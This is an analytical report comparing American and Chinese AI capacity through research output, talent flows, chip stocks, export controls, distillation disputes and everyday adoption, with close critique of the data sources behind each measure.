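The two sources disagree more about citations. In Stanford HAI's data for 2024, China had 17.8% of the papers and 20.6% of the citations, while the United States had 7.3% of the papers and 12.6% of the citations, so the average American paper was cited about one and a half times as often as the average Chinese one. Hung found the reverse for 2025, with about 38 citations per Chinese paper and 15 per American one. An average of 38 is very high for papers at most about a year old, so the underlying data may be flawed.

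Hung also compared shares of "high-impact" papers, meaning those with more citations per year than three-quarters of AI papers. Among the 12 countries and blocs compared, China had about 48% of these papers and the United States had 13% or 14%. Stanford HAI counted only the 100 most-cited papers of each year, about one in 2,600. American authors contributed to 64 of the top 100 in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while Chinese authors contributed to 33 and then 41. The American lead therefore shrank from 31 papers to five.

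Counting only papers accepted at leading conferences, where reviewers reject most submissions, is another way to filter out weaker work. American institutions produced about 32% of the papers at one such conference in 2026 and European ones less than 10%, according to The Star's *Basically a Chinese racket* (2026). Tsinghua University in Beijing had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford.

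None of these filtered counts includes work that companies keep secret. Companies working without outside partners produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, although companies built more than 90% of the notable models released in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they use to train several of their largest models. Hung suggests that American researchers moving from universities to companies may explain part of the fall in the US share. Since DeepSeek still publishes papers about its main models, the counts probably understate American research more than Chinese research.

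### Patents and notable models

China's lead is even larger in patents. China accounted for 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12%, according to Stanford HAI. But American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010, and Chinese patents 30%. Chinese patents probably have fewer citations partly because many of them are new, since China's share of grants was below 20% a decade ago. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country.

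It is less clear whether China or America learns more from the other. Stanford HAI found that American filings often cite Chinese patents, but Chinese filings cite American ones far less. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, concluded that China still learns more from America. It also found that private Chinese firms cite patents from universities and state-owned companies more often than those of other private firms, which suggests that the state's patents aren't filed just to raise the count.

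Incentives also affect these numbers. Hung points out that China's national AI strategy explicitly prioritized academic output. A university that rewards its staff for each paper or patent will get more of both, whether or not the ideas improve. Companies can patent an idea, which means publishing it, or keep it secret. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) adds that Chinese patents are hard to enforce abroad, which limits their commercial value.

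Counts of notable models reflect the work of frontier developers more closely than counts of papers or patents do. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or had historical significance. For 2025 it includes 50 American models, 30 Chinese, five South Korean, one French and one British. Using Epoch's revised figures, Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region in 2025. An earlier edition of the AI Index gave 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024, but Epoch has since added older models to the list, so comparing those figures with the 2025 counts would wrongly suggest that China doubled its output.

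Each model on the list counts once, however good it is. Alibaba had 11 in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, though Anthropic's were generally more capable.

The number of AI papers a country publishes doesn't predict whether it will build the best model. The EU and the UK together published 15% of the world's AI papers in 2025 and the United States 12%, yet the United States produced 25 times as many notable models. China already published almost twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2010, but the breakthroughs in deep learning that soon followed came mostly from Western researchers. A high paper count may still help a country that also has the money and chips to use the ideas.

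### Where researchers train and work

In 2020 MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, began tracking the authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The tracker treats the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published a successor in September 2026, which Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, describes. The earlier figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

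| Conference year | Tracker | Work in the US | Work in China | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 42% | 28% | nearly half |
| 2022 | Carnegie China | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | Carnegie China | 34% | 41% | 57% |

The two trackers differ by four percentage points on the American share in 2022, but both show a large shift towards China. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, The Economist also repeated MacroPolo's exercise for 2025 and found that half of the researchers had started out in China. That is seven points below Carnegie China's figure.

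Carnegie China called these researchers the "Navy Seals" of AI, but the conference had 25,677 authors, so the group is less select than the name suggests. It traced the full careers of more than 10,000 of them, using histories they had entered themselves when submitting papers. The method also leaves out anyone who doesn't publish. Google was the top employer in 2022, but Peking University has since taken first place. Some of that change, and some of the American decline, may come from American companies publishing less rather than from researchers moving to China.

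Migration data suggest that fewer people are leaving China, rather than that many are rushing back. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions, Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 still in the United States in 2025, ten in China and three elsewhere. Even a small number of returnees can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who had studied at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to found Moonshot AI.

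Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States, so their sample is a better guide to how many leave than the Hoover Institution's, which seems to show the opposite. In 2026 Hoover, a think tank at Stanford, examined the careers of 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had never worked or studied outside China, and most of those who had trained in the United States had gone back. But a sample of people who worked for a Chinese company will naturally include many who returned to China or never left.

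American employers still depend heavily on Chinese graduates. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, up from 27% in 2019, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Stan, using Carnegie China's figures, reports that the share has since risen another four percentage points.

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that in 2025, 30 Chinese researchers were working on AI in the United States for every researcher in China who had moved there from the United States. The ratio appears to compare people already living abroad, so it doesn't show how many moved that year. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants to attract more researchers from abroad.

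Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, including a fall of 80% in the last year alone. Slightly more people still arrived than left. However, the data exclude researchers in China, so they can't show how many moved between the two countries or support Stanford HAI's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. Digital Science ranks China first, with 30,000 active researchers, but Stanford HAI counted 220,520 "authors and inventors" in the United States, so the two must define talent differently.

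US immigration rules may well be reducing the number of researchers in the United States. Carnegie China attributes the shift partly to tighter US visa policy, especially for Chinese graduate students in science, and partly to better jobs in China. The Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

### An index that rewards regulation

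Some researchers combine all these measures into a single score for each country. In *Quantifying the AI Gap*, Li and Yin (2025) gave the United States 68.1 points out of 100 and China 59.4. They scored each country on each indicator by its position between fixed low and high reference values, then grouped the indicators into seven components, with weights set partly by expert judgement.

| Component | Maximum | United States | China | US lead |
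|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 | −2.9 |

Papers, patents and people barely affect the 8.7-point American lead, which comes mostly from investment, model quality and policy. Policy supplies 3.6 of those points despite having a tenth of the weight. Moving that weight to social impact, which covers public acceptance and everyday use, would cut the lead to 2.3 points.

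The index also seems to reward size. China scores 59.4, far above its highest-scoring region, East China, at 40.0. That makes sense if many indicators are national totals, but then a large country can score well without being especially advanced.

The policy component of Li and Yin's index matters most for the argument about regulation. It draws on a ranking of governments' readiness for AI and on counts of policy documents. Li and Yin justify the high American score by citing a more mature system of governance and a dramatic increase in federal and state action on AI legislation. More AI legislation therefore raises a country's score in their index, whereas Huang complained that state legislation of the same kind was a burden.

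If Huang is right, the policy component should be scored the other way. Swapping the two countries' policy scores would leave the United States ahead by only 1.6 points, without any change in its models, companies or researchers. The index can't be used to test whether regulation slows AI development, because Li and Yin assumed the answer when they decided how to score regulation.

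## Computing power, electricity and money

On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese models improved about as fast as the best American ones between mid-2025 and mid-2026. By most Western estimates, China has only a seventh to a fifth of America's AI computing power. If computing power alone set the pace of AI development, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind. US export controls on chips are based on the idea that computing power matters greatly, so their effects are a useful test of what sets China's pace.

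### Counting other people's chips

Neither government publishes an inventory of the AI chips in its country, so researchers have to estimate the totals. They first need a common unit, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

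Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This unit is based on the maker's rated speed, but real performance also depends on memory, the links between chips and software. The software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

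Epoch counts chips mainly from the accounts of the companies that sell them, then uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out who bought them. It credits each chip to its owner, so chips that a Chinese developer rents from a Malaysian company don't count as Chinese. Smuggled chips don't count either.

Customs records give a better idea of where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. Customs records can also reveal smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

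Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about two million. If Epoch is right about the computing power that wasn't smuggled, the total could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million.

Satellite images can help researchers estimate the computing power of individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to follow a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The researchers judged that a building was operating when it looked complete and coloured smears on the images showed that its cooling-tower fans were spinning. They estimated the site's power supply from its cooling equipment, then its computing power from the power supply and the likely type of chip.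 By August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so simply counting data centres would be misleading.

Researchers also compile lists of known clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the listed clusters' performance and China had 15%. But the list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to the web page *US vs China*. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same kind of data, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because China discloses little.

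### Does China have 39% or 10%?

Some Chinese figures put China ahead. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, give China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" and the United States 31%. They cite the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. However, their reference links to CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), which gives China 52% and the United States 19%. The next edition, from 2022, gives 45% and 28%, so the 39% presumably comes from a later one.

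| Estimate | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2021 edition | 2020 | 19% | 52% |
| CAICT, 2022 edition | 2021 | 28% | 45% |
| CAICT, as quoted by Qian and Liu | unclear | 31% | 39% |
| Epoch AI, known clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, customs and production data | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

Even on CAICT's figures, China's share was falling and the American share was rising.

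For its 2022 edition, CAICT multiplied the number of AI servers shipped in each of the last six years by the average computing power of an AI server that year, then added up the results. If it used similar averages for both countries, a server with modest chips for analysing camera footage would count about as much as one that trains language models. Sales data may also miss the chips that Google designs for its own data centres.

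The CAICT figures are also old. Stanford HAI found that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total grows 36-fold in three years, so the chips of 2022 would make up less than 3% of the total in 2025.

The best reason to doubt the 39% is the Chinese government's own count. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that China's National Data Administration counted 1.59 million petaflops of intelligent computing at the end of 2025 and ranked the country second in the world. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second, roughly what an H100 can do with 16-bit numbers. If the Chinese figure also refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 9%, close to Epoch's estimate.

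That may be a little generous. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an earlier official figure of only 788,000 petaflops in June 2025. Computing power could hardly have doubled in six months, so the two counts probably covered different things.

Chinese developers can't use all of this capacity for frontier models, either. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report on AI computing centres, found that some centres are much busier than others and that those built by local governments and state-owned companies in particular needed to improve. Unused chips spread across several provinces are also a poor substitute for a single large cluster, and the report says that training a large model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips.

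### Huawei's chips

China's own chip production is far too small to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's expected output is 5.9 million chips, with the power of 23 million H100s, because each of its chips is much faster. According to shipment figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's chips alone added the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about as much as China's total stock at the end of 2025.

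Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Half of Huawei's output in 2026 will probably use slower memory instead. Epoch estimates that another 430,000 Huawei chips will use leftover Samsung memory and memory smuggled in during 2025, and only 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory from China. Once the foreign stock runs out, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

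China's processors are also behind. US controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival, TSMC. Huawei's best chip of 2026 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older.

The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch assumes that the Huawei chip costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 performs 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Moving data is often the slowest part of running a finished model, so Huawei's chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. Huawei also partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking 384 of them into a single system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard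 rack.

### Electricity and construction

Chips limit China more than electricity does. The Horinger site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, Huawei's whole chip output for 2026 would need less than two gigawatts. China has more than 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity and produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

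American companies need far more power than Chinese ones because they have far more chips. A recent Nvidia chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. Nvidia's output for 2026 will therefore need about 16 gigawatts, most of it in the United States if past shares hold. Local opposition or a shortage of grid connections can leave expensive chips idle. The forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* predicts that electricity will hold back the United States but not China. It gives China a serious chance of overtaking after 2030, partly because China might by then have mastered the most advanced chipmaking machines.

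The first building at Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to operation, and Epoch's average for the site is about two years from the start of a building's shell. Those times don't fit the idea that China puts up data centres almost overnight, but they are shorter than the three years Huang gave for an American data centre, although he may have counted from a different starting point. Another building at Horinger was almost structurally complete in February 2025 but didn't start operating until May 2026. Huawei may have been short of chips to put in it, but satellite images can't confirm that.

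Europe has less computing power than either country. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that it will have about 5% of the world's total in 2031, compared with 15% for China.

### A 23-to-one gap in investment

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to 2026 AI Index figures reproduced in *US vs China*. That is 23 times as much, but America has only five to seven times as much computing power as China, so the investment figures probably miss more of China's spending than America's.

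The total for private investment omits what large companies spend from their own revenue. It also omits state money, which matters more in China, where local governments and state-owned companies have built many of the computing centres. 谷 reported an estimate by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that China's market for AI computing was worth $19 billion in 2024 and would reach $25.9 billion in 2025. That is more than twice the total for private investment.

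American companies' own spending is missing too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year. Including this spending would widen the gap in dollars but could narrow the ratio. The forum post on Huawei estimates that American companies invest only four or five times as much as Chinese ones.

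Revenue also matters, because it pays for the next round of chips. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Four years of chip controls

The October 2022 controls applied to chips that exceeded limits on how fast they compute and exchange data. Nvidia responded with versions for China that stayed just below the limits, including the H800, an H100 with slower links. DeepSeek trained the base model of R1 on H800s. In October 2023 the US government extended the controls to the H800, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20.

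The Trump administration also restricted the H20 in April 2025. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold none in China the following quarter and that its H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei then became the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. The administration soon relented, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

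The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That many H200s would equal more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026. But Beijing blocked imports of Nvidia's chips and pressed companies to buy Chinese ones, and on 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China, according to press accounts cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

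All these rules concerned chips that entered China, so Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. Epoch AI described this in April 2026 as generally legal. Renting became more popular after the US cracked down on smuggling in late 2025. Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips by renting them in data centres outside China, and those chips were vital to training Kimi K3.

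The licensing rule of 19 November 2026 targets this practice. The licence threshold is about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s per data centre, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). A training run that takes 90 days on 10,000 H100s would take more than three years on 750.

The rule had effects within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026). Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive before the end of the month, but the rule stayed in place.

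### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation saves computing power for a developer that is behind, especially when finding a good answer takes many attempts. If the developer's own model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, it must generate a million tokens on average to get one correct solution to learn from. A stronger model that succeeds half the time needs only 20,000, and it runs on somebody else's chips. However, the developer must still train its own base model, which takes a great deal of computing power.

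Anthropic said in September 2026 that it suspected nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models were part of distillation campaigns. According to 陳, Anthropic named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI among the companies responsible. Moonshot had denied in July that its K3 model's performance came from distillation and credited its own architectural improvements.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained from them. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 200 billion, about 1% of the tens of trillions of tokens that developers use to train a large model. But that 1% could matter a lot if it consists of worked solutions to hard problems. Anthropic also counted the exchanges itself, and outsiders can't tell from the total how many came from distillers rather than ordinary heavy users.

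Researchers could measure the effect of training on a stronger model's answers by training two copies of a model, one with those answers and one without. But only the Chinese developers know which answers they used, so an outsider could estimate the effect for a typical model but not for K3. A model that resembles Claude in style wasn't necessarily trained on answers collected from Claude, because the internet contains a lot of text that Claude has written.

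OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation much more aggressively since September 2026. According to an article in The Information cited by Parekh, Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text. Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If so, Moonshot still finds distillation useful, whatever role it played in K3.

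### Late models

Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that these measures were slowing Chinese developers. Its sources said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind schedule (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One source blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new limits on computing power could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

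The chip rule can't explain much of the delay so far, since it took effect only a week before the report and existing data centres were still in their 90-day grace period. GLM-5.5 is also an ambitious model, with about three trillion parameters, four times as many as its predecessor. Developers often miss deadlines for simpler reasons, too. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which is the same size as that predecessor but which the company says performs like a model three or four times as large.

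Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. K3 came out in July 2026, so in that case K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. Moonshot has started renting more chips in Europe and may try training on Chinese ones, so it might not lose all its computing power. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and people at Chinese companies have reason to portray the controls as either crippling or useless, depending on their audience.

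A longer interval between releases would increase China's average lag even if each new model were as close to the American frontier as the last. Because the lag grows between releases, its average is the lag on release day plus half the interval. Doubling the interval from six months to twelve adds three months to the average. The increase would be smaller if another Chinese developer released a better model in between, and larger if the shortage of chips also made each release weaker.

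DeepSeek's researchers reached a similar figure in internal discussions in October. They thought the gap could widen to nine months, from three to six, if American companies stopped distillation completely. The discussions came before the chip rule, so the estimate presumably leaves out any further loss of computing power.

### Do the controls preserve the lead?

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the export controls preserve the American lead and that selling H200s would help Chinese developers close the gap. On this view, China kept up until 2026 largely because its developers got around the controls by renting American chips, smuggling them or learning from American models. The Council expects them to slow down as Washington and the American companies block these methods.

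The other view is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the controls to the rise of models that need less computing power, and notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that was technically plausible. A Huawei executive has said that domestic chipmakers have largely overcome the American controls.

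Huawei's production figures don't support the executive. The company makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, partly with leftover foreign memory, so it hasn't overcome the curbs yet. The argument about efficiency is stronger, but Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them on several times as many chips. Efficiency helps China catch up only if its developers keep their methods secret or if extra computing power brings ever smaller gains.

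The two views could also both be right at different times. The controls may slow China for five years and leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten. But Beijing wanted such an industry well before October 2022, so the controls would not be the only cause.

Better evidence may arrive in 2027. If access to American chips sets China's pace, Moonshot, which trained mostly abroad, should slow more than developers that own enough chips in China. The lag should grow most on tasks that need huge training runs. If scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient, they should need less training compute than their American rivals to reach the same score, and that advantage should keep growing after the controls tighten. Researchers could check this only if developers disclosed how much computing power they used or outsiders could estimate it well.

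American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation in September and the government restricted rented chips in November, so either change could cause a slowdown in 2027. If Z.AI and Moonshot slow down equally, even though Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres, the safeguards would be the more likely cause.

None of this would show whether American rules slow American developers. Export controls can preserve the American lead by slowing China, without improving any American model or bringing it out sooner.

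## Deployment and everyday use

Chips and money explain less about who benefits from AI than about who builds the best models, because a country gains most from a model when its factories, hospitals and offices use it. Economists call this spread into ordinary use diffusion. By several measures, China does better at diffusion than at building the most advanced models, although the measures that put it furthest ahead are also the easiest to misread.

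### Why use might matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks analysts judge countries' technological power too much by who invents things first. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he argued for giving more weight to diffusion capacity, a state's ability to spread innovations through its economy.

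He argues that higher productivity leads to greater power. A technology such as electricity is useful in almost every industry, but firms take decades to retrain their workers and redesign their factories around it. Most of the gain therefore comes long after the invention and goes to the countries where the most firms make those changes. If one country does this better than its rivals for long enough, its economy outgrows theirs, and a bigger economy can support a bigger army.

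A country has a diffusion deficit if it is much better at inventing technology than at adopting it. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) uses the Soviet Union after the Second World War as an example, because its economy made poor use of its impressive science. The United States of the late 19th century was the opposite. To measure China's deficit, Ding sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, into those about invention and those about adoption. China ranked far higher on invention than on adoption. But his data predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how quickly China has adopted today's AI.

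Ding (2023) limits the argument to economic growth, and told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that invention may be the right measure for other purposes, such as national prestige. It is probably also the right measure for hacking, since an intelligence agency needs one very good model, even if few people in the country use AI. Ding's argument is also weaker if AI speeds up AI research, since a small lead in invention could then grow before anyone else had time to adopt much.

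*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's book, and Daniel Drezner titled his contribution "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Politics certainly matters in China, where the government has set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI.

### AI Plus: targets and results

The State Council launched the "AI Plus" programme in August 2025 to cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. According to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, "smart terminals" and AI agents should reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, lists further targets of 90% by 2030 and ubiquitous use by 2035, and calls them lofty. In January 2026 several ministries and agencies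 published a separate plan for factories, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

It isn't clear what China's 70% penetration target means. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney found no guidance on how officials would measure it. Smart terminals are devices such as phones and computers, so China could get much of the way to the target as people replace their phones, even if factories don't change how they work.

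Most results so far come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body. It counted 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, 2.4 times as many as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). The state broadcaster 央视新闻 reported in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026) that the number had passed 700 million, just over half the population, by mid-2026. These figures imply gains of about 29 million users a month in 2025 and at least 16 million a month in the first half of 2026.

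*我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) makes clear that the 700 million is an estimate. It is also a poor measure of how much people use AI, because someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a programmer who works with one all day. In CNNIC's survey, 76% of users asked AI questions, but only 32.5% used it for work summaries, minutes or slides. Ding's argument depends more on this second group than on the people looking up recipes. The group is still large, at about one in six people in China.

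CNNIC reports that more than 30% of manufacturers above a certain size use AI. China usually sets that threshold at annual revenue of 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million. An industry ministry official gave the same figure for "major large and medium-sized enterprises", according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The two descriptions don't cover quite the same firms. Neither figure distinguishes a factory that has reorganised its production around AI from one that uses it to check a single product.

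AI Plus may not have caused much of this adoption. DeepSeek released R1 seven months before the programme began, and people in countries without one also took up chatbots quickly. The government is also assessing its own policy, and local officials who know Beijing's 70% target have a reason to overstate adoption.

### Why the surveys don't match

These numbers are hard to compare with Western ones because CNNIC divides the number of users by the whole population, including babies, while Western household surveys usually leave out children. The same habits would therefore produce a higher percentage in Germany than in China. CNNIC's method gave 42.8% at the end of 2025, but dividing by the number of internet users would have given 53.5%.

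Business surveys are also hard to compare. Official surveys in the United States and Europe include services and many firms too small for the Chinese count, and small firms tend to use AI less. A lower Western percentage could therefore reflect a different mix of firms. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to ask firms of the same size and industry the same question about the same period.

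Usage records from AI companies show what customers use AI for and don't depend on what people remember or admit to. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, and a Chinese company's records would miss most Americans. At best, researchers can use a company's records to compare its American and European customers.

### Downloads and tokens

Downloads of open-weight models are at least counted the same way for every country. Hugging Face (2026), an American company that runs the main website for sharing such models, found that Chinese models had 41% of downloads over the previous year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives figures for popular new models only: 44.2% Chinese, 27.9% American, 2.7% British and 2.4% German.

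These download shares are by the developer's country rather than the user's, so an American firm that downloads Alibaba's Qwen adds to the Chinese total. The figures measure how popular Chinese open-weight models are, not how many Chinese firms use AI. They also leave out the closed models that most leading American developers sell.

Some of the comparisons are unfair. Fortune (2026) compared Alibaba's claim of more than three billion Qwen downloads with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face, while Alibaba's total covers every platform, including a Chinese one. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), which is about five times Google's total rather than seven.

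Even a fair count of downloads is a poor guide to the use of advanced AI. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), no model from 2026 had reached the top 25 by August, and models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the website's history. Kimi K3 is about 3,000 times the size of a billion-parameter model. An automated testing system can also download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that downloads a large model once may use it to serve millions of customers.

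Online marketplaces come closer to measuring use, because they count the tokens that models process. OpenRouter lets programmers reach many companies' models through one account. In the week of 3–9 August 2026, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of its 69 trillion tokens, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally*. The figures exclude what people type into ChatGPT and what large companies buy directly from OpenAI, although the article calls them "global AI token usage". OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models, so cheap models probably do better there than elsewhere.

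Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. If a Chinese model costs a quarter as much per token as an American one, it brings in a quarter as much for the same number of tokens. Chinese models can therefore process about half of OpenRouter's tokens while the companies behind them earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Chinese models inside American companies

Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated this use. On 20 November 2026 their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published "Beijing's AI Playbook", based partly on documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

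Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures would not capture their use. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI, but this became public only when an independent developer recognised the base model.

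This is good evidence that large American companies rely on Chinese models for ordinary work, but it can't show how common that is. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees also cited the 41% share of downloads as evidence of widespread use in the American economy, but those downloads came from all over the world.

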